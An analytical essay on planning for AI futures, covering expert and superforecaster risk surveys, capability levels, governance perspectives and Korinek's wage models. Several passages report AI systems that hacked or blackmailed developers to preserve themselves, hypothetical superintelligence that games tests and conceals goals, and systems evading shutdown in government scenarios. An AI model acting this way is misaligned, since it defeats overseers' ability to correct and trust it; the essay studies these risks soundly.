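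Part of the gap may still come from different assumptions about capability, because "powerful AI" covers a wide range. The worried group's median year for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If the sceptics expected AI to stay just above the 95 percent mark for centuries, they were assessing a weaker technology than the worried group was. A separate estimate for superintelligence would have shown how much of the disagreement was about the danger itself.

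### Conditional trees

In a third project, which overlapped with the other two, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for nearer-term events that would change people's minds. *Conditional Trees* uses diagrams to link possible events to a final outcome, and records how much each event would raise or lower the outcome's probability. The outcome they used was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and they counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction.

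The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their own probability of extinction and then named events, each at least 10 percent likely, that would change it substantially. A team of writers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough for someone to settle later. Eight superforecasters gave one-minute answers to all of them. The researchers used these answers, along with judgements from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shortlist for a longer survey. Eleven experts also rated parts of the shortlist.

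McCaslin and colleagues needed a measure of how informative a question is. An event that would change everything but will almost certainly not happen is a poor guide, and so is a likely event that would change nothing. Their measure, the value of information, therefore weights the size of each possible change by its probability. Let U be the final outcome and c the event:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

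Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no outcome whose probability moves from p to q, it equals q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The researchers then divided the result by its maximum, the value of learning for certain whether U will happen. The final figure is the percentage of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

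The measure also distinguishes A from B. The answer to "Will AI reach the superintelligent level by 2050?" would remove about 17 percent of A's uncertainty about catastrophe and about 45 percent of B's, even though both start with a 4.65 percent probability of catastrophe. Early evidence on whether superintelligence is coming should therefore be more useful to B than to A.

No question in the study averaged close to 45 percent. The superforecasters' highest average, 6.3 percent, was for an event in which AI unintentionally kills more than a million people by 2050 and experts then judge that the world's response has not reduced the risk. The second highest, 3.6 percent, was for one in which AI systems shut large numbers of people out of voting, banking, travel or other basic activities by 2030. The highest-scoring of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms scored 0.28 percent. It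 was about whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence (making it pursue the goals people intend).

The superforecasters rated 13 of the interview questions in detail, and nine of those were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, and the difference was statistically significant. Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant.

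Single answers account for much of this. One superforecaster put the chance of AI shutting people out of basic activities at only 0.5 percent, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. The question scored 25 percent for that person, which raised the average for all eight. The ranking of individual questions is therefore weak evidence, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on it heavily.

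The superforecasters gave machines a 53 percent chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, but learning that this had happened would not, on average, have changed their estimate of the probability of extinction. The experts would have raised theirs by 40 percent. A planner who assumes that risk rises with capability is therefore siding with the experts in an unresolved dispute.

The groups would also have revised their estimates in opposite directions on learning that there would be no aligned AGI by 2070. The experts would have multiplied theirs by 1.5, and the superforecasters by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI of any kind. Their answer doesn't show that stopping alignment research would make people safer, because the study allowed any link between events without distinguishing causal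 ones. For the same reason, governments can use the results to decide what to monitor, but not to choose which actions to take.

Many forecasters' initial answers also broke the law of total probability. If someone gives superintelligence a 15 percent chance, and catastrophe a 20 percent chance if superintelligence arrives, their overall probability of catastrophe must be at least 3 percent. The survey checked for this error and prompted people to revise their answers.

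In a later exercise, seven superforecasters estimated the risk in each of the 16 combinations of four events and saw the total their answers implied. Their average probability of extinction was 0.94 percent, compared with 0.25 percent in the main survey, because two of them had raised their estimates about fourfold. Working through the combinations may have revealed dangers they had overlooked. But more than six months had passed since the main survey, so news about AI could also explain the change. Nobody yet knows whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate over such long periods, and the first of the questions will not resolve until 2030.

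### The expert panel's scenarios and dates

Since June 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that drafts literature reviews and books holidays but rarely finds new ways to solve difficult problems. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The slow scenario is close to the assistant level, and the rapid one is close to the threshold of the superintelligent level.

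The average expert's figures were 28 percent for slow progress and 23 percent for rapid, which leaves 49 percent for moderate. The institute first published them as the probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the institute had instead asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

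The objection is correct. An expert may answer 23 because she is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid", or because she sees a 23 percent chance that the whole panel will choose it and otherwise expects no one to. In the first case she is predicting disagreement among the panelists, and in the second she is predicting the state of the world. The institute has since corrected its wording, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new version, in which the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress was rapid. One of the report's authors still defends reading the answers as probabilities of the best match, arguing that such questions draw on the wisdom of crowds and allow the institute to reward good answers.

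The post also objected that even the slow scenario assumed too much progress, which might lead respondents to expect more than they otherwise would. It was right that omitting a stagnation scenario can bias answers. But its view of the slow scenario has held up poorly, because GPT-6 Astra's results in research-level mathematics already exceed parts of that scenario.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's later median estimates of the risk in two of these scenarios. If progress to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 percent. Other harms depend less on the scenario. The experts expect Americans to report $46 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2031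 after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress.

The post summarises the catastrophe figures as a five-fold increase in risk, but that increase may not all be caused by speed. Experts wrote that fast progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. But rapid progress by 2030 would also suggest that powerful AI is easy to build, and the figures include any effect that has on the risk. The institute says only that they "partially identify" the added risk.

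The 2 percent figure assumes slow progress only until 2030. A world that meets this condition could still reach superintelligence in 2045, so the figure is not the risk of a century at the assistant level. This may partly explain why the rapid-progress figure is more than twelve times the slow-progress figure for 2030 but only five times for 2050 and 2100.

Combining the two surveys would produce an overall risk that looked like the panel's own estimate, although nobody on the panel had made it. For example, if the risk by 2100 after moderate progress were between 2 and 10 percent, the law of total probability would give an overall risk of between 3.8 and 7.8 percent. The weights in that calculation would be predicted shares of a vote, averaged in 2025, and the risks would be medians from a survey held in 2026.

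The panel's dates for AGI also depend on a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The survey asked for a year only on the assumption that this would happen. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median of 2047.

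The 2050 estimate assumes that AGI arrives this century, so a report that experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out the one-in-five chance that it does not. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 50) and 20 percent by 2039 (0.8 × 25). The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, which happens in about 2057 if the chance rises in a straight line between the published points. The finance ministry would use 2050 to study what AGI would do to tax receipts once it came, and 2057 if it wanted the date by which AGI was as likely as not to have arrived.

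### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The UK government and OECD scenario sets give no probabilities, but some individual authors do, including the economist Anton Korinek. As described earlier, Millett argued for giving probabilities because people who assign explicit numbers have to defend their judgement. The surveys provide two more reasons for giving them.

How much to spend on safety depends partly on how likely each level is. Suppose a programme would cut the chance of catastrophe at the superintelligent level by ten percentage points and do nothing at the other levels. A, who gives that level a 15 percent chance, would expect the programme to cut overall risk by 1.5 points. B, who gives it 5 percent, would expect a cut of only 0.5 points. Officials who receive the three levels without weights will have to use their own to decide how much to spend, and nobody will be able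 to check the weights they used.

The other argument is that people can learn from numbers that turn out to be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. For gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Nobody could have measured the error if they had only described one scenario with a gold medal and another without.

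The best argument against probabilities comes from the same research. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so a good record so far gives no reason to prefer 0.12 percent to 20 percent. The wording of a question can also affect the answer more than the respondent's knowledge does. When the institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median was 5 percent. When it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, but even a thousandth of that effect would be far larger than the gap between A and B.

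Adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable. In the top capability trajectory in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Take-Off scenario adds misaligned systems, widespread loss of jobs and a race in which developers neglect safety, so it is less probable than the trajectory alone. The probabilities of several such scenarios would also total well under 100 percent. Scaling them up to 100 would give each scenario some of the probability that belongs to futures none of them describes. The institute's panel avoided this by asking which scenario would be the best match, so that every possible future belonged to one of the three.

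Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially ones nobody has prepared for, instead of debating precise odds. They add that tools developed for hard cases often work in easier ones. This is good advice for deciding which plans to draw up, but it is less useful to a treasury that must divide a fixed budget between them, though some decision rules work without probabilities.

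Both sides have a strong case, one for capability levels and the other for storylines. Capability levels can cover every possibility without overlapping, so it makes sense to give each one a probability, which forecasters can correct as evidence arrives. Storylines lack this property and are better left without probabilities. The finance ministry could put the chance of general-level AI by 2039 at 20 percent or more, since that level includes some systems that don't meet the panel's stricter definition of AGI. It would give no probability for the story in which firms stop hiring junior staff and parliament is slow to agree on a new tax.

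## The case for analysing outcomes separately at each level

Once the finance ministry has a probability for each capability level, it must still decide whether to analyse the levels separately or publish a single report on "the effects of AI". The argument for separate analysis starts from three claims: the main ways AI could go well or badly differ between levels, researchers have different kinds of evidence about each level, and different policies would help at each. If these claims are true, a verdict on AI as a whole averages cases that have little in common, and people who reach such a verdict are likely to apply evidence about one level to another.

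### The main dangers

People direct AI at the assistant level, so most of the harm comes from people who misuse it, errors that nobody catches, and users who depend on it too much. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example of misuse in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether they are selling a product or stealing passwords. They also describe an error in the company Epic's software for warning hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in testing, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, where a warning has to come before the prescription, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

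At the general level, employers could replace people in most office work, and the owners of the AI could gain a great deal of power. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) summarises an argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called the "intelligence curse". Rulers who get their income from oil depend less on an educated and productive population, so they have less reason to pay for schools or allow freedoms. If firms could produce wealth by renting AI workers, citizens of rich democracies would lose the bargaining power that comes from doing necessary work, and their governments might also have less reason to pay for schools or allow freedoms.

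At the superintelligent level, the main danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Most goals are easier to achieve with more energy and computing power, so a system that could outplan every human opponent might take resources that people need to live. Nobody would then be able to correct its goals.

The possible benefits also grow with capability. In the UK government's 2026 scenarios, AI contributes to drug discovery even if progress slows. If AI matches most people, it transforms health care, and if it outperforms experts, it compresses decades of scientific breakthroughs into years.

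Planners need more than one scenario for each capability level, because the level limits what can happen but does not determine it. Two of the UK scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, both assume general AI. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, unemployment rises as high as in a recession, and only half of the people AI replaces find new work. The difference comes from laws, shortages of computing power and how many companies control the leading systems.

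### The kinds of evidence

Researchers can observe what AI does at the assistant level, for example by auditing the sepsis software or measuring how much people use chatbots. One study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

The evidence about general AI is mostly historical analogy. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the electrification of factories, while Drago and Laine draw on oil-rich states. These comparisons are informative, but the conclusions depend on which cases are chosen. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a rich democracy with AI workers might resemble Norway more than the states that inspired Drago and Laine's theory.

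At the superintelligent level, researchers rely mainly on theory. *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives separate arguments for different disasters. The argument AI Impacts finds most suggestive is that some advanced systems will be powerful and have goals, and that those goals will probably be bad for people. It considers this plausible but "not watertight". It also lists general objections, including that none of the reasoning is rigorous and that nobody has tested this style of reasoning empirically.

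Amadori and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems hacked or blackmailed their developers to preserve themselves, although the systems were not capable enough to succeed. These results are some evidence that such behaviour is not pure fiction. But predicting a superintelligent system's behaviour from them still requires assuming that the tendency would survive further training and that developers would fail to stop it.

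Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help to establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent, but the asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10 percent chance in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects events that have yet to unfold. A speculative risk can still be large enough to deserve attention, as the asteroid's was. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, research into whether people can control very capable systems is more valuable than its critics assume.

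Even a correct forecast of AI's capabilities may be of little help in predicting its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". His predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong, even in direction, as he conceded in a discussion with one of the two. This is only one essay, but it suggests that the finance ministry could know exactly how capable AI would be in 2034 and still misjudge the consequences.

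### Policies that help at one level and hurt at another

Testing software under real hospital conditions could prevent another failure like the one at Epic, and email filters can stop many phishing attacks. Neither would help people who lost their jobs to general-level AI. For them, some writers propose a universal basic income or a shift of taxes from labour to capital. Those measures would not control a superintelligent system. Alignment research and limits on who may build such a system are meant to do that.

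Even a government with enough money could not adopt every useful policy, because some policies that help at one capability level conflict with those that help at another. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that releasing models openly spreads power and gives defenders better tools, but also risks releasing a superintelligence that nobody can control. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make a superintelligence easier to monitor, but it would also concentrate power, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone who relied on it. Officials therefore cannot usefully decide whether models should be open without considering how capable the models are.

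This claim also has limits. Transparency rules, whistleblower protections and early warning systems should help at every level, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor recommend them. A government can adopt them before it finishes analysing each level separately.

### Evidence in the wrong place

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to the paperclip thought experiment shows how easily people can carry evidence from one level to another. In the experiment, an AI system takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. They reply that nobody would give such a system so much power, because it would fail easier tests first. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

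This is a good argument about systems whose behaviour people can judge. But a superintelligent system might pass every test because it recognised them as tests, and then behave differently once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect advances in AI to make it easier to detect. They may be right, but the robot's failure is not evidence of this, because it doesn't show whether people can detect deception by systems more capable than themselves.

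It is also a mistake to judge less capable systems by the risks of superintelligence. Nobody could switch off a superintelligence, but that is no reason to keep sepsis software out of hospitals.

People also confuse AI's capabilities with their effects. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and many users were disappointed. They found this strange, because they had argued that AI would change society slowly even if its capabilities advanced fast. A weak new model is evidence about how soon AI will reach the next level, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how quickly firms will reorganise their work around the models they have.

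### Where people expect progress to stop

Many public disputes about AI are at least partly about which level it will reach. People who expect progress to stop short of general AI tend to worry about biased or false output. Those who expect it to stop at general AI worry more about jobs and the concentration of power, and those who expect superintelligence worry about control. Each group may think the others are neglecting the real problem, even if they would all agree about what would happen at each level.

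In September 2026, several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport (2026), a computer scientist, replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He first argued that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines and that enlarging language models will not be enough. This disagreement is about whether AI will reach superintelligence, so evidence about how a superintelligence would behave could not resolve it.

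Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, which the table compares.

| Doctrine | Superintelligence soon? | Could people control it? | What supporters expect | Likely attitude to policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Yes | Yes, its operators could | The first state or company to build it can overpower all others | Win the race, or stop rivals |
| Extinction | Yes | Probably not | Humanity dies out or permanently loses power | Solve alignment before anyone builds it |
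| Replacement | Usually doubted | Control is not the main concern | AI takes over many human tasks, but states and markets survive | Stay competitive and manage the disruption |

Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect AI to automate AI research, so that a small lead grows until rivals cannot catch up. They think the leader could then develop weapons that disable an opponent's defences cheaply. President Trump expressed this idea at the United Nations in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Sinha (2026) quotes him in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* and objects that such language distorts people's understanding of computer systems and misdirects policy. This is another reason to define the highest level by ability rather than outcome.

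Those who predict dominance and those who predict extinction both expect superintelligence soon, and both think that a system pursuing its own goals would defeat human efforts to restrain it. They disagree about whether developers will learn to control it in time, so their dispute is about outcomes at a single capability level, superintelligence.

The replacement doctrine is less coherent. It covers nearly everyone who shares neither of the more dramatic expectations, from people who expect only modest automation to people who expect almost nobody to have a job. Amadori and colleagues also place essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in it, though both predict dramatic progress within a few years. Amodei has separately put the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10 to 25 percent. Two of the paper's four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns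 against the development of superintelligence.

People can also agree about capability but disagree about the danger, as the sceptics and the worried group did in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project.

Speed is another source of disagreement. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sceptical that AI will soon improve itself, become superintelligent and transform the world, but thinks that the best sceptical arguments dispute only how fast and how far these changes will go. Two people who expect superintelligence eventually may plan very differently if one expects it in five years and the other in fifty.

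### Dafoe's three perspectives

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, divides the subject by the form advanced AI might take. The superintelligence perspective focuses on an agent far more capable than any person. The ecology perspective covers many different AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. The third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, that can change economies and armies even if no single system is very impressive.

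The ecology perspective exposes a weakness in capability levels. A thousand specialised systems, each superhuman at one task but none superintelligent, could together do strategically important work that no group of people could match. A planner who looked only at the best general system might conclude that the world was still at the assistant level.

Dafoe also describes structural risks, in which a technology changes the conditions under which everyone acts. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, fast-moving armoured warfare and climate change, but it is hard to blame any one person for these results, and there was no final safety check that could have prevented them. Governments that prepare only for accidents and criminals will miss these harms.

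He treats the three perspectives as compatible. Someone who worries mainly about superintelligence still needs to understand how ordinary AI is changing politics and the economy, because those changes will shape the world in which a superintelligence appears. He recommends a varied portfolio of research, with more attention to the leading developers if rapid self-improvement seems likely, and to wider institutions if it does not.

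### Boundaries, inherited choices and overlap

Capability grows continuously, so any boundary between levels is partly arbitrary. Like the voting age, it can still be useful if conditions on either side differ enough. Small improvements in AI can make a large practical difference, as Aguirre's 20-step task shows. For systems near a boundary, such as the best ones of late 2026, a profile of separate abilities is more useful than a level.

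A more serious objection is that outcomes at one level depend on choices people made at the level before. Gradual disempowerment is one example. As AI becomes more effective, organisations delegate more decisions to it, and those that hesitate fall behind competitors that do not. Amadori and colleagues consider this especially likely in military settings. In the UK's Transformation Economy scenario, people keep final approval of major strategic decisions but override AI less and less. Humanity could lose control through many individually sensible decisions, without a hostile act by any machine.

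A scenario for a higher capability level should state what it inherits from the lower ones. Suppose superintelligent AI recommends a new budget to a finance ministry in 2045. If the ministry's economists have kept producing their own forecasts, they notice that something is wrong with the recommendation. If they have relied on AI for ten years, nobody on the staff can check it. The capability level is the same in both cases, so a planner who studied superintelligence on its own, starting from today's institutions, would miss the difference.

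Systems at different levels will also coexist. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of prediction software to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. A company could have superintelligent AI in its data centre while courts in the same city still used simple regression. Each new level therefore adds dangers to the existing ones, and phishing will still need attention after general AI arrives.

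The hardest cases for the argument for separate analysis are serious harms that can occur at more than one capability level. According to the UK government's report, cyberattacks, dependence on AI and systems outside human control could all cause significant harm even without dramatic gains in capability. In its Open Frontier scenario, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030, but operators still lose control of some systems, which coordinate vast numbers of copies, gather resources and evade shutdown.

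Dafoe describes another catastrophe that could happen without general AI. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. If better sensors and image analysis allowed one country to locate another's submarines and missiles, either country might be tempted to strike first. Planners who considered catastrophe only under superintelligence would miss this risk.

These examples show that the same kind of harm can occur at more than one level, but with very different consequences. In Open Frontier, rogue systems cause service outages, but skilled people are still better than AI at strategy. In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts, has concealed its goals, and has significant control over critical systems. People in Open Frontier therefore have a much better chance of recovering. A planner who compares losses of control across levels should ask whether people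 could detect the problem, stop it and repair the damage.

### The normal technology objection

Narayanan and Kapoor reject superintelligence as a planning category, even though they accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the important property is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people have always gained power by using tools. They would therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than those people.

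Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sequence in which greater capability gives AI systems more power, which may lead to a loss of control. Those who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they try to ensure that powerful systems share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, through audits, monitoring, restricted access and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold.

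The comparison with people who use AI works only if the people contribute something. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person with an AI partner can hardly do better than defer to it. They think few important tasks resemble chess, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers can test these predictions, but governments need scenarios at the superintelligent level so that, if the predictions prove wrong, they have already considered a world in which human advice no longer improves on AI's.

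Another of their reasons is that no one can plan very far ahead in detail. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have imagined an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They add in their guide that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only within the rival worldview, and that people who mix the two worldviews risk contradicting themselves.

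The analogy is weaker than it looks, because nobody in 1780 was raising money to build power stations, whereas several companies now say they intend to build superintelligence. Preparation also doesn't require a detailed picture of 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies by whether each would make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. They are therefore using superintelligence as a planning category, even if they consider the outcome unlikely.

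Their guide also says that AI developers are nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That claim has not held up well. Williams cites a November 2026 assessment in which METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself. But faster progress on benchmarks does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, which is that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because many limits on AI's power, such as slow experiments and cautious institutions, lie outside the system.

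In 2026 the argument turned to misuse. Thompson (2026), a journalist, asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI was normal, agreeing that it had been slow to affect jobs but suggesting that its dangers in cyberattacks and biology might justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that employment and misuse involve different mechanisms. Firms have to reorganise before AI changes employment, but an attacker can use a new capability at once. The danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the capability.

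They still prefer stronger defences to restrictions on AI companies. For instance, governments could help schools and hospitals find flaws in their software, and require better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. They estimate that restrictions would give defenders a few extra months at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. The argument is strong when defenders can use the time and tools they have. It does not settle whether people could control a system more capable than themselves, and *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly leaves out military AI, on which the dominance doctrine depends.

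Planners should still accept part of the objection and state in each scenario how much power people have given AI systems, as well as what the systems can do. A superintelligent system that can only answer mathematical questions in a sealed laboratory poses a different problem from one that runs the electricity grid.

### Separating the levels, then studying the transitions

Planners should still analyse each level separately, because the typical dangers, evidence and policies differ. They should then study how the world gets from one level to the next, because habits and institutions that persist through a transition shape later outcomes, and some dangers arise mainly during transitions.

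AI that builds its own successors is the clearest example of a risk that spans two levels. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control, and that securing and monitoring AI systems would then matter much more. General AI could do this work, and any mistakes in its goals might pass to the superintelligent systems it built. A study of either level alone could miss the period when people still had a chance to find those mistakes.

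Slow progress can also speed up suddenly. In the UK's Slow Burn scenario, AI falls short of the general level in 2030, and developers look for new designs to overcome its limits. According to the report, a sudden breakthrough might later catch institutions unprepared. A ministry that had stopped monitoring AI because it considered this scenario safe would be poorly placed to respond.

Acting early can sometimes do more than responding late. Dafoe compares risk factors for catastrophe to smoking, since policies that reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investing in chemotherapy. A comparable policy for a government would be to keep enough trained staff to check AI's advice, because this has to start before the advice becomes too difficult for anyone to check.

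The length of a transition determines which policies can take effect in time. Suppose a finance ministry needs four years to draft and pass a new tax on capital, and starts when general-level AI arrives in 2034. The tax will take effect in 2038, which is six years before superintelligence if it arrives in 2044, but two years too late if it arrives in 2036. To have the tax in force by 2034, the ministry would have to start in 2030, while AI is still at the assistant level.

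## Wages and growth at each level

Economists disagree about whether AI will eventually reduce what people earn from work, which matters to a finance ministry deciding whether to start drafting a tax on capital in 2030. The answer depends heavily on how much human work AI can do. In a single model, wages can rise for as long as people have enough tasks that machines can't do, and collapse when machines can do nearly everything.

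### Korinek's scenarios for the IMF

*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, describes three scenarios. Under business as usual, AI automates some cognitive tasks, and the workers it displaces move into jobs that are more productive on average. In the second scenario, AI advances over 20 years until it can perform every human work task, which devalues labour. In the third, AI reaches that point in five years. Korinek took these timelines from Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

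Korinek gave each scenario a probability "greater than 10 percent" and said he was highly uncertain. These figures are minimums, so the total could be little more than 30 percent, and any of the scenarios could be the most likely.

His main reason for planning for all three scenarios is that leading experts disagree so much. A government that plans for only one is exposed if another occurs, like an investor who holds shares in only one company. Scenarios also make risks concrete enough for officials to test how taxes, safety nets and financial rules would fare in each. He suggested starting small programmes that a government could expand later, such as a modest basic income, and having a team of experts regularly revise the probability of each scenario. The team would track AI's test results, investment in AI, its adoption by firms and, eventually, productivity and employment.

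The scenarios differ more in timing than in capability level. Business as usual resembles the assistant level, but the other two end with AI that can do everything people can, which is the top of the general level. None ends with AI that only matches the median professional.

### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh present the model behind these scenarios in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They divide work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine would need. As computing improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks, while people can still do all of them.

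Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L the amount of labour. The tasks complement each other, so having plenty of slides doesn't make up for having nobody to answer questions. Labour therefore earns more than capital only while it is the scarcer of the two, which requires:

K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

If machines can do 80 percent of tasks, the right-hand side is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, so labour stays scarce only if the economy has more than four units of capital for each unit of labour. Below that ratio, too many people compete for the tasks that machines can't do. Some go back to work that machines can also do, and the wage falls to what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

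In their main simulations, Korinek and Suh assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that tasks replace each other poorly. While labour is scarce, their equations for output (Y) and the wage (w) then simplify to:

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

w = Y² (1 − Φ)² / (A L²)

A is general productivity. Once labour stops being scarce, output is A(K + L) and the wage is A. The table uses these equations with A and L set to 1.

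| Tasks machines can do | Output, K = 4 | Wage, K = 4 | Output, K = 8 | Wage, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 3.20 | 2.56 | 3.56 | 3.16 |
| 60% | 4.00 | 2.56 | 4.88 | 3.81 |
| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 | 6.61 | 3.93 |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 8.33 | 2.78 |
| 90% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 1.00 |

With four units of capital, the wage more than doubles as automation makes the economy more productive. It peaks when machines can do about 55 percent of tasks, then falls because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. By 80 percent, it is back to its starting level. Doubling the capital moves the peak to about 67 percent and nearly triples the wage at 80 percent, but extra capital does not raise wages once machines can do every task.

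Automation also makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and wages depend on whether this investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh work out the long-run result when some tasks always remain too complex for machines. With their parameters, capital can grow by 18 percent a year. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages grow by 2 percent a year indefinitely. Faster automation raises wage growth until the share shrinks by 9 percent a year, when wages grow by 18 percent. At a rate of 15 percent, wages grow by only 6 percent. Above 18 percent, capital never catches up, so wages fall to the machine's level and stay there.

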